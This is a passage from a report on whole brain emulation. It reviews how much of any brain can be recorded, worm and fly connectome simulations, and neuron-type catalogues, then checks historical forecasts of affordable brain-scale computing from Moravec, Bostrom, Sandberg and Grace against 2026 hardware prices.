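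| Mouse, visual cortex | 70 million | 75,000 | 6 to 10 | 14 sessions of 80 minutes |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | Enough to catch each spike | 10 to 20 minutes |

Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Human recordings cover about one neuron in 860 million.

Zebrafish recordings cover most of the brain's neurons, but one picture a second can't show when each spike happened. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which a protein glows when calcium enters an active neuron. To account for both coverage and speed, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the measurements per second of each neuron, counting at most 200. A complete zebrafish recording would supply 20 million measurements a second. The actual one supplied about 70,000, or 0.35%. The widest mouse recording supplied about 0.014% of what a complete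 mouse recording would.

Voltage imaging, which uses dyes or proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, is fast enough. One team recorded 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons this way at over 200 measurements a second, but reported data from only one fish. The method needs bright light that damages cells, so sessions usually last only minutes.

The total amount of data is also small. Public archives hold roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, according to a count that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. Recording a whole mouse brain for one hour would produce 70 million neuron-hours, so the archives hold the equivalent of less than three minutes of one mouse brain, or about a seventh of a second of a human brain.

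Better instruments will probably run into physical limits before they close the gap. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years, and faster since optical methods arrived. At the older pace, going from a million neurons to a whole mouse brain would take about 30 years, and going from 100 human neurons to all of them would take about 150. However, tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep in a mouse brain. Electrodes reach deeper, but covering a human brain with them would destroy it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore rule out ever recording a whole human brain.

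### Why watching neurons isn't enough

Even a complete recording might not settle how the neurons work. If two neurons always fire together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third may drive both. Researchers have to stimulate or silence one of them to find out.

More than one set of connection strengths can produce the same firing rates, so a model that matches recorded rates may still have the wrong strengths. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons and adjusted its connections to fit recordings. Its firing rates and responses to moving patterns were realistic. Rimehaug and colleagues later compared the model with the same kind of recordings on a different measure, the flow of current through the cortex's layers, and it didn't match. To get a match, they had to change the connection strengths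 and add feedback from other areas.

A connectome can reduce the number of experiments needed. A fly brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but synapses connect only 0.01% of them. If unconnected neurons hardly affect each other, as Pospisil and colleagues assume, researchers need to test only about two million pairs. The worm results give reason to doubt that assumption. Even with a connectome, a human brain would have up to 200 trillion connections to test. Testing one a second would take six million years, so a human project has to measure a sample and generalise from it.

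### Ten years of worm simulation

Sceptics of brain emulation often complain that ten years of attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* brought no progress, even though its connectome dates from 1986.

The complaint had some basis. In 2012 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote that no one had come close to simulating the worm's whole nervous system. In a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he attributed this to a lack of good models of the worm's neurons. Most of them don't spike, they are harder to record from than mouse neurons, and the connectome didn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit.

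OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, ran into the same gaps. Its team had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and borrowed the rest from other species. By 2018 its simulated worm could crawl, but the simulated body sent nothing back to the neurons, so the worm couldn't react to its surroundings.

BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects 136 detailed model neurons to a body with 96 muscles in a simulated environment. The neurons respond to what the simulated worm senses, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. When the researchers removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the simulated worm moved forward less well.

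BAAIWorm makes the claim of "no progress" out of date, but it is far from an emulation. It has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one behaviour. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and grouped the others by function. They used a computer search to find synapse strengths that reproduced recorded activity, rather than measuring them, so the model matches that activity partly because it was fitted to it. The match is also loose, with a reported mean squared error of 0.076 for the correlations between neurons, so they are typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

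Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks, with no biology built in, on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds), and each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. By extrapolation, predicting nine times as far ahead, about two minutes, would take about 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms.

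At 16 minutes per worm, the experiment would take 2,240 hours of imaging. Microscope time costs $20 to $100 an hour, so the imaging would cost between $45,000 and $224,000 before wages. That is surprisingly little, which makes the cost of microscope time a poor explanation for the gaps in the worm data. Zanichelli and colleagues blame organisation, because the data are scattered among laboratories that collect them in different formats for other purposes, and no single laboratory has all the skills.

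### What the fly model predicted

The fruit fly is a better example of what a connectome can do. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the map of an adult fly's brain to build a spiking model with over 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed the same simple rule. The researchers based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, and its sign on which chemical the neuron was predicted to release.

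That left one number to fit, a scale factor for all the synapses. The researchers set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. Then they used the model to predict which neurons would respond when others were stimulated, and which neurons a behaviour needed. The predictions matched experiments on real flies in 91% of 164 cases. The model also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments supported this.

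This is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that much of a circuit's function follows from its wiring. But the tests concentrated on the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already knew well and in which signals travel fairly directly from sensors to muscles. The score would also mean less if most of the tested neurons had no effect, because a model that always predicted "no effect" would then do well too. Philip Shiu, who built the model, also co-wrote the 2025 survey that reports the figure.

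The model also leaves out the constant activity of a real brain, since its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. It has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and no learning, and it represents dopamine, which adjusts whole circuits, as a simple excitatory signal. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level.

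Putting such a model in a simulated body makes a more striking demonstration but not necessarily a better test, because lifelike movement is weak evidence that the neurons behind it are right. The NeuroMechFly team gave a virtual fly part of a connectome-based visual system and had it follow another fly. But Vaxenburg and colleagues made a virtual fly walk, turn sharply in flight and steer along winding trenches with an ordinary artificial network that contained no fly wiring. A much stronger test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in a real fly and compare what goes wrong.

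### Seung's parts list

Seung proposed a way to avoid measuring every neuron. Neurons fall into types, and cells of one type generally behave alike, presumably because they have similar ion channels in similar places. He suggested that researchers catalogue the types, build one model of each, and reuse it for every neuron of that type in every normal brain. The connectome would then be the only information unique to a person.

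Using one model for all neurons of a type saves little for the worm, whose roughly 300 neurons belong to about 100 types. Nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. A human brain has far more neurons per type, so the saving should be much greater.

As an invented example, suppose the human brain has 5,000 types of neuron, researchers record 100 cells of each type, and each recording costs $1,000. Recording the cells would then cost $500 million. Synapses would add more, because their behaviour depends on the types of neuron at both ends, and 5,000 types allow 25 million possible pairings. If 1% of those pairings occur and each takes ten recordings, they would cost another $2.5 billion. The total would be $3 billion, or about 3.5 cents per neuron in the brain.

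| If this is true | The project must measure | Cost under the same assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Each type behaves the same in everyone | Every type, once | $3 billion for all future emulations |
| Types behave differently from person to person | Every type, for each person | $3 billion per emulation |
| Neurons of one type differ within a brain | Every neuron | $86 trillion per emulation, for the cells alone |

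The work in the second row may be impossible as well as expensive. Researchers can record from human cells in slices of tissue, but they get the tissue from operations that patients need anyway, and these remove only small pieces from a few regions.

Individual differences alone don't refute Seung's proposal. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, a preference each fly keeps for days. Seung could reply that these differences are in the wiring, which the project would map anyway. His proposal fails only if cells of the same type, wired in the same way, behave differently.

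The evidence on Seung's idea is thin and mixed. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, using shared settings for each cell type. After they trained the model to detect motion, its neurons responded in several of the ways biologists had found in real flies. Wang and colleagues trained one artificial network on data from eight mice. When they adapted its shared core to a new mouse, it performed better than a network trained on that mouse alone. But when another team pre-trained a network on two zebrafish, this did not improve its predictions of a third fish's activity. The mouse and fish networks don't model neuron types, so they test Seung's idea only indirectly.

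Cataloguing the types of neuron has been slow. The Blue Brain project's recent model of rat cortex sorts the neurons in a single region into 60 types by shape. Its builders still had to fill gaps in their data with measurements from mice, rats of other ages and neighbouring brain areas.

Instead of measuring only types or every neuron, a project could stain for certain proteins while making the map, if the amounts of those proteins predict how a cell behaves. Researchers can now image about 20 proteins in small samples of expanded tissue. As with PRISM's colour codes, each round of staining would mean imaging the tissue again. Nobody yet knows which proteins would be enough to predict a cell's behaviour.

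Seung also acknowledged that models of how connections change are much cruder than models of electrical signals, and he expected them to take many more years to develop. He added that a connectome with a parts list may not be enough if chemicals that drift between neurons outside synapses turn out to be critical. The worm experiment by Randi and colleagues, published years later, makes this second concern more serious.

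### Measuring one living brain

The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2026 review, led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, that starts from differences between individuals. Zhang and colleagues discuss digital twins, models that represent one living person and are updated as new measurements of that person arrive. They argue that a twin's accuracy depends on how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the brain, and they propose ranking models by the biological data behind them instead of by the number of neurons.

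Existing human-sized simulations rank low by that standard. The review classes them as partial counterparts of a brain, which reproduce selected features without tracking the original. Jianfeng Feng, who comments on the work in the article, is at both Warwick and Fudan, where researchers built the 86-billion-neuron simulation, so this criticism does not come from rivals.

Zhang and colleagues expect human twins to combine exact wiring from electron microscopy of small samples, statistical estimates for larger areas, and brain scans that adapt the model to one person. Such a model would cost far less than a full connectome and might be good enough to compare treatments for a patient. It wouldn't be a whole brain emulation, because statistics can't recover the particular synapses that hold a person's memories.

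Unlike a twin, an emulation doesn't require repeated measurements of the original. Mapping destroys the brain, so the project has to capture it at one moment and never has to update the copy. But this also makes the emulation hard to check, because nobody can stimulate a neuron in the original brain to see whether the emulation responds in the same way. Any recordings for comparison have to be made before the person's death, and they would cover a tiny fraction of the neurons.

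### Which parts have a price

Zanichelli and colleagues give prices for instruments and for their use, but nobody seems to have published what it would cost to use them to gather the knowledge a human emulation needs.

| Item | Published price |
|---|---|
| Two-photon microscope for calcium imaging | Over $500,000, plus $20 to $100 an hour |
| Equipment for recording single cells with a glass pipette | $50,000 to $150,000, plus $200 to $500 a day |
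| Electrode-array system | $50,000 to over $250,000, plus $500 to $2,000 per replacement array |
| High-field brain scanner (7 tesla) | Over $10 million; scanning costs about $1,000 an hour |
| Comprehensive mouse programme, including the map | $100 million to around $1 billion |
| Stimulating every worm neuron and recording the effects | None |
| Models of all human neuron types and their synapses | None |
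| Rules for learning and for chemical signals outside synapses | None |
| Checking a finished human emulation | None |

The most surprising missing cost is the one for the worm. Haspel and colleagues proposed the experiment in 2023 and expected it to take thousands of hours, but they published no budget. The experiment is small enough to cost properly, and an estimate would help to price the same work in larger animals.

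The cost range for a mouse programme covers mapping as well as recording, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't say how much of it is for functional data. Wellcome's estimate for proofreading alone is at least seven times the top of that range, so a total of $1 billion is possible only if mapping first becomes much cheaper.

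## Early forecasts of when brain-scale computing becomes affordable

Early forecasters concentrated on computing because it has a longer price history than any of the project's other costs. They estimated how much computing a brain simulation would need, assumed that the price would keep halving at a steady rate, and worked out when somebody could afford it.

### The waiting-time formula

The argument fits in one line:

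years to wait = halving time of the price × log2(cost today / acceptable budget)

The logarithm is the number of times the price must halve to match the budget. Suppose a computer costs $10 billion, its price halves every two years, and a project has $1 million. The price must fall 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 halvings, or about 27 years. With a budget of $1 billion, it must fall only tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings, or less than seven years. The thousandfold larger budget requires about ten fewer halvings, which brings the date forward by 20 years at this rate.

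Mistakes about the brain have little effect on the forecast in this formula. If the computer has to be ten times as powerful as the forecaster thought, the wait grows by only 3.3 halvings. Mistakes about the halving time have a much larger effect, because it multiplies the whole wait. If a forecaster expects 20 halvings at one a year but each takes two years, the forecast will be 20 years too early.

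The formula also covers only one component at a time, so a project that needs both a computer and a map has to wait until both are affordable. The formula gives no date for knowledge whose cost nobody has estimated, such as how each type of neuron behaves.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Merkle's 1989 forecast for mapping the brain relied on steadily falling computing prices. The best-known forecast of when computers would match the brain itself is Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He expected $1,000 machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

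He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A million fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

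Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and so estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total.

This estimate is for matching a brain's abilities, not for copying its neurons. It assumes 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. The spiking model priced earlier needs about 28,000 per neuron.

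Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it, and counted the match as support. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the check adds very little.

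The journal published reviewers' comments with Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, objected to scaling from the retina to the brain by volume because the two tissues are built differently. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too low. But a smaller ratio gives a smaller brain estimate, of 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure would be too high.

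A separate calculation by Sandberg does support his objection. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 spikes a second and each spike takes one instruction, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec replied that volume was a far better guide than neuron count. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice their size, so he expected evolution to get the most computation from each unit of volume, however many cells it used. He also rejected counting spikes, because the result of the computation matters, not the number of signals used to produce it. The cerebellum gives some support to his first point, since scaling by neuron count would assign most of the computing to its tiny cells.

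His measurement of the retina is a bigger problem than his choice to scale by volume. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume, and the estimate falls to 2.7 million MIPS. That is within the range obtained by scaling by neuron count.

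Moravec needed a price trend to turn 100 million MIPS into a date. Personal computers offered just over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to figures of his that Bostrom quotes. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same money would take a millionfold improvement, or about 20 halvings of the price of computing. That would happen by 2017 if the price halved every year, by 2027 if it halved every 18 months, and by 2037 if it halved every two years. Moravec reported that computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

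He expected the pace to hold because earlier warnings had failed. In the mid-1970s, engineers gave reasons why chip features could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, and manufacturers then solved the problems one by one. He thought that single-electron transistors and molecular switches would take over when ordinary transistors reached their limits. This was reasonable evidence that progress would continue, but much weaker evidence that it would keep the same pace.

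One reviewer, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, thought suitable hardware might already exist. He guessed that a $20 programmable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators, which would provide 3 million MIPS for less than $6,000. At that price, Moravec's 100 million MIPS would have cost about $200,000 in 1998. Moravec answered that the advantage of special hardware might not last, since ordinary processors were already taking over the work of modems. He also mentioned graphics chips as a success for special hardware, and their advantage has lasted, since the Fudan simulation ran on them.

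### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s and gave a history of them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). A 2009 revision appears in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015), an article for AI Impacts.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
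| Late 1970s | No new figure | Supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | Home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's 1974 forecast depended on a project as large as the Apollo moon programme. Nobody funded one, and by the end of the decade he had stopped expecting it. The forecast failed because he overestimated what people would pay, regardless of whether his estimate of the brain was right.

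Between the mid-1980s and 1998 he raised his estimate of the computing required tenfold, after basing it on brain volume instead of neuron count, and cut the budget tenfold. Computing prices therefore had to fall a further hundredfold, or halve another 6.6 times, which should have delayed the forecast date. The date barely moved because his newer data showed prices falling faster.

By 2009 Moravec thought the cost of computing was falling more slowly. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, a hundredfold gain in 12 years, or one doubling every 1.8 years. At that pace, they would close the remaining 10,000-fold gap to brain-scale computing around 2033. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI Impacts knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

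### What people would pay

Moravec's date assumes that nobody will run a humanlike machine until its computer costs about $1,000. In his 1998 paper, he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but he saw no reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on one artificial person when millions of real people were available. Scientists needed the supercomputers for calculations that no human could do.

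Grace thought someone would pay about $1 million for a brain-scale computer, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid around $50 an hour is worth roughly that much. A $1,000 machine used 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than its work would earn, so buyers would not wait for the price to fall that far.

Her argument is better than Moravec's, though her $1 million figure depends on how long the machine works. At $50 an hour, three years of work comes to $1.3 million if the machine runs continuously, or $312,000 if it works 40 hours a week. Even the lower figure is about 300 times Moravec's threshold. In comparing the machine with existing humans, Moravec also overlooks the wages an employer has to keep paying them.

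The thousandfold difference in budget equals about ten halvings in the price of computing. Grace assumed that this price fell tenfold every four years, so her threshold moved the date 12 years earlier. She converted Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which she priced at $3 an hour in 2015. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware was all that mattered, the robot revolution should already have begun.

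The first emulation would be a research project and would not need to cover its cost by working, so neither threshold suits it. In a July 2000 exchange between Robin Hanson and Robert Bradbury, one participant thought scanning a single brain could be worth spending billions of dollars.

### The Extropians exchange of April 2000

The Extropians were futurists who hoped technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. In April 2000, members of their mailing list argued about brain computing in a thread called *Neuron Computational Requirements?* Paul Hughes, who thought Moravec had ignored what happens inside neurons, asked how much machinery it would take to replace one. Hanson, an economist, pointed him to a 1992 simulation of a Purkinje cell, one of the cerebellum's few large neurons.

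Hughes reported that an Intel i860 processor took almost an hour to simulate a single neuron firing once, even in a simplified model. The i860 ran at roughly 40 MIPS, so one firing took more than 100 billion instructions. If all 86 billion neurons in the brain needed that many instructions per firing and fired once a second, simulating them would take about 10^22 instructions per second. That is a large overestimate, because few neurons are nearly as big as the simulated one.

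Ken Clements made a much simpler estimate for a similar cell. His program scales and adds up 100,000 inputs at ten instructions each. That takes a million instructions per firing, so a 1,000-MIPS machine could compute 1,000 firings a second. The program does about 100,000 times less work because it ignores how voltage spreads through the cell's branches. Sandberg agreed with Hughes that simulating a neuron wasn't trivial, but thought modellers could simplify many of the branches and chemical networks without losing much.

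Billy Brown defended the retina method. He argued that if engineers know how much computing it takes to reproduce the retina's work, other pieces of brain the same size should need the same amount, give or take an order of magnitude. Hughes replied that nobody had yet duplicated the functions in question. Bradbury thought that once people understood what neurons compute, they could write software or build hardware to compute it more efficiently.

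Hanson accepted Bradbury's argument but thought it missed the more interesting question of how good the technology was now and how fast it was improving. He compared asking what simulating a brain would cost "eventually" to asking what anything would cost eventually, since improvement might never stop. Emulation, which he called uploading, is attractive because it copies the brain's software without anyone having to understand it, so savings that depend on understanding the brain can't be used to predict when emulation will arrive.

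He listed five quantities to estimate, and Sandberg answered two days later.

| Hanson's quantity | Sandberg's answer in 2000 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neuron types | Perhaps 1,000 | No complete catalogue |
| Scanning resolution needed | About 1 micrometre | Tens of nanometres or finer |
| Share of types with a working model | Could be estimated from published papers | Unknown |
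| Computing and memory per neuron | Possible to estimate for detailed models, but no figures to hand | About 28,000 FLOP/s for a spiking neuron, 2.8 billion with one compartment per synapse |
| Cost of scanning | Likely to fall a good deal | About $100 per neuron for zebrafish, including tracing |

The share of neuron types with a working model determines when emulation becomes possible at any price, while computing and scanning costs determine only when people can afford it.

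Sandberg's most serious mistake was to assume that a scan at a resolution of 1 micrometre would be enough. Hal Finney pointed out within hours that this was far too coarse, because the gap at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres wide. The storage estimate earlier in this report uses voxels 18 nanometres wide, which would require imaging 170,000 times as many voxels as Sandberg's resolution. If imaging costs are proportional to the number of voxels, they would have to halve another 17 times before a scan became affordable. Bradbury was also sceptical about scanning, and expected little improvement in slicing without advanced nanotechnology. He was too pessimistic, since machines can now cut sections 40 nanometres thick.

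To measure progress in simulation, Hanson suggested comparing the computing needed by two simulations of the same type of neuron from different years, and assuming exponential improvement between them. This would include gains from better programming as well as better hardware. For example, the 22-fold gain between the two K computer runs equals about 4.5 halvings. But the two simulations may differ in ways other than their date, and two points aren't enough to tell whether progress was exponential.

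Hanson ended by asking whether computing or scanning would turn out to be the limit, and whether anyone could upload a brain for $1,000 by 2100, or even by 2050.

### Bostrom's dates and the roadmap's

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. His lower estimate for the brain was Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second, and his upper estimate was his own figure of 10^17, for simulating each neuron separately. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Leading AI laboratories might wait up to a decade longer for machines of the same power.

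In a postscript written in 2000, he changed the measure from the speed of the best machine to the amount of computing that about $100 million could buy. This was a better measure because a government can always build a faster machine by spending more, even if prices stay the same.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave dates for when simulation at each level of detail would become affordable. It assumed that computing becomes ten times cheaper every 3.7 years on supercomputers and every 6.4 years on commodity computers. The $1 billion dates below are the roadmap's $1 million dates moved 11 years earlier for supercomputers and 19 years earlier for commodity computers.

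| Level of detail | FLOP/s | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, commodity trend | $1 billion, supercomputer trend | $1 billion, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5: compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6: small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

For a simulation at the level of spiking neurons, the projected date when the computing would cost $1 million shifts by 23 years depending on which trend is used. The roadmap also appears to misprint the figure for that level as 10^18 instead of 10^19, but this shifts the date by only four to six years.

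The supercomputer dates were already wrong when the roadmap appeared. They imply that $1 billion would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008. Roadrunner, the fastest computer that year, performed 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly a sixtieth of the implied figure.

### The hardware forecasts against 2026 prices

Moravec's $1,000 machine nearly exists if we count only arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched at $999 in 2025, peaks at about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is over half of his 10^14 instructions per second, and nearly twice the FLOP/s that Grace considered equivalent to his figure.

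But he also asked for 100 terabytes of memory, and the card has 16 gigabytes. At $10 a gigabyte, 100 terabytes would cost $1 million. To fall to $1,000 by the end of the decade, that price would have to halve ten times in about four years. Moravec, like Bostrom, assumed memory would keep pace with speed. With memory included, his machine only now costs about what Grace thought people would pay.

| Forecast | Hardware target | Forecast date | Result by 2026 |
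|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions per second and 100 terabytes for $1,000 | 2020s | Arithmetic close, memory 1,000 times too expensive |
| Bostrom, lower | 10^14 operations per second in the best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper | 10^17 operations per second in the best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Reached in 2018 |
| Roadmap, commodity trend | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 billion | 2023 | Reached in 2022 |
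| Roadmap, supercomputer trend | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 | Missed, still about $345 million |
| Grace | 10^18 FLOP/s for $100 an hour | 2027 | About $10,000 an hour |

Bostrom's forecasts were good. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and Summit, another American supercomputer, passed 10^17 on the standard speed test in 2018. El Capitan also meets his $100 million test, since its price works out to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s per $100 million.

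The roadmap's commodity trend was also accurate for a large project. Frontier, an American supercomputer with a contract price of about $600 million, passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, a year before the trend's date. The supercomputer trend's date was 14 years too early. The roadmap's memory forecast was less accurate. It was that the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4 would cost $1 million by 2019, but they would cost $80 million at 2026 prices.

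Most of the forecasts that failed assumed the price of computing would halve faster than it did. Moravec mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech built in 2004 for about $6 million. It performed over 10^13 operations per second, at about $600 per billion operations per second. AI Impacts put that price at $3 in 2015, and for El Capitan it is 34 cents. The price fell about 200-fold in the first 11 years and about ninefold in the next 11, so the halving time lengthened from 17 months to about three and a half years.

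These machines aren't strictly comparable, and the figures leave out the low-precision arithmetic that chipmakers have improved most for AI. Still, the slowdown is large enough to matter for the forecast dates that haven't yet passed. For the commodity trend's date of 2042 to hold, the price of 10^18 FLOP/s must fall from $345 million to $1 million by then, which takes 8.4 halvings. At one halving every three and a half years, the price would reach $1 million around 2055.

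### Affordable hardware and an emulated brain

Computers have reached Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second without producing an emulated brain, and he never claimed that this speed would be enough. He made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to build an intelligent machine on them. Emulating a brain would require more detailed, neuron-by-neuron knowledge. *Brain limits*, an early essay on Merkle's website, had also predicted that hardware would soon overtake the brain while software remained a major challenge.

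In 1998, Hanson had objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing was the obstacle there. Hanson argued that progress in those fields wasn't evidence that faster computers would help where the obstacle was missing knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more computing, but thought that computing was limiting progress for the time being.

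Sandberg later added scanning and neuroscience to the forecast. For *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), he ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen levels of detail, computing trends and budgets between $1 million and $1 billion. Emulation arrived only when a project could afford the computer, scan a brain and had the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. In the scenarios where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing was the last requirement met in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

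The median depends heavily on the curve for computing prices. Sandberg used an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, and in a fifth of his scenarios computing never became cheap enough. When he used a plain exponential, the median moved later, to 2115, even though that curve never levels off. This happened because the exponential followed the slow long-run trend instead of the faster progress after 2000. He warned that the results largely reflected his own guesses.

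His model also included how long scanning would take but not what it would cost, which probably explains why scanning was so rarely the last to arrive. At $1 per neuron, less than anyone has yet achieved, a map of the human brain would cost $86 billion. That is about 40 times the cost of the $2.1 billion computer for a spiking model, and more than three times that of the $26 billion computer for a five-compartment model in real time. Mapping is therefore the more expensive limit, which answers Hanson's question of 2000, unless an emulation needs far more detailed neurons. If it needed as much detail as the mouse cortex simulation, the computer would cost $21 trillion, as much as some of the highest estimates for the map.

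The price of the spiking model's computer alone would have to halve 21 times to reach $1,000. To get there by 2050, it would have to halve every 14 months, and to get there by 2100, every three and a half years. The size of that machine depends largely on memory, whose price halved only about every four years between 2004 and 2024. At that rate, the computer would cost $1,000 around 2110. The price of the map would have to halve 26 times to fall from $86 billion to $1,000. At the historical pace of one halving every five years, that would take about 130 years, and nobody has yet brought the price down to $86 billion.

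## How limited budgets shape such projects

A project that can't fund everything it needs has to divide its money between people and equipment, and decide whether to start now or wait for lower prices. Hanson and Moravec debated both choices in March 1998. They were discussing AI, and their target was 100 million MIPS, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities. But the same reasoning applies to any project that depends on a falling price.

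### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Moravec blamed 30 years of slow progress in AI on a lack of computing power. The field's pioneers had machines of about 1 MIPS in 1960, and a typical AI workstation was no faster in 1990. Hanson asked whose computer determined the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could have sped up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

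Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money, and that the few millions spent on it over several decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. Cheaper parallel machines had disappointed him. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer.

Moravec accepted that moving all the equipment to 1% of the AI sites would have given each of them 100 times as much computing power, equivalent to about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, the change would still have been worthwhile, because each remaining site would have had ten times as much money. That is equivalent to 3.3 years of progress if the price of computing halves every year.

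Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard workstation with its support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 10^8 MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, the field spends $200 million a year. The price must halve 20 times before a workstation for the same money is a million times faster, so success comes in year 20. Moravec next cut the number of researchers in the model and gave those remaining bigger machines.

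| Researchers | Computing each, in workstations | Moravec's date | Unspent each year | Date if they spend it all | Researcher-years by Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Year 20 | Nothing | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | Year 19 | $50 million | Year 18.4 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | Year 17 | $87.5 million | Year 16.1 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | Year 14 | $99 million | Year 12.4 | 140 |

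Moravec left the saved salaries unspent. With 125 researchers, wages take $12.5 million and computing takes $100 million, which leaves $87.5 million of the $200 million budget. If the researchers spent the whole budget, each would have $1.6 million a year, including $1.5 million for computing. That would buy the equivalent of 15 workstations instead of eight. Since log2 15 is 3.9, success would come about 3.9 years early rather than three, in year 16 instead of year 17.

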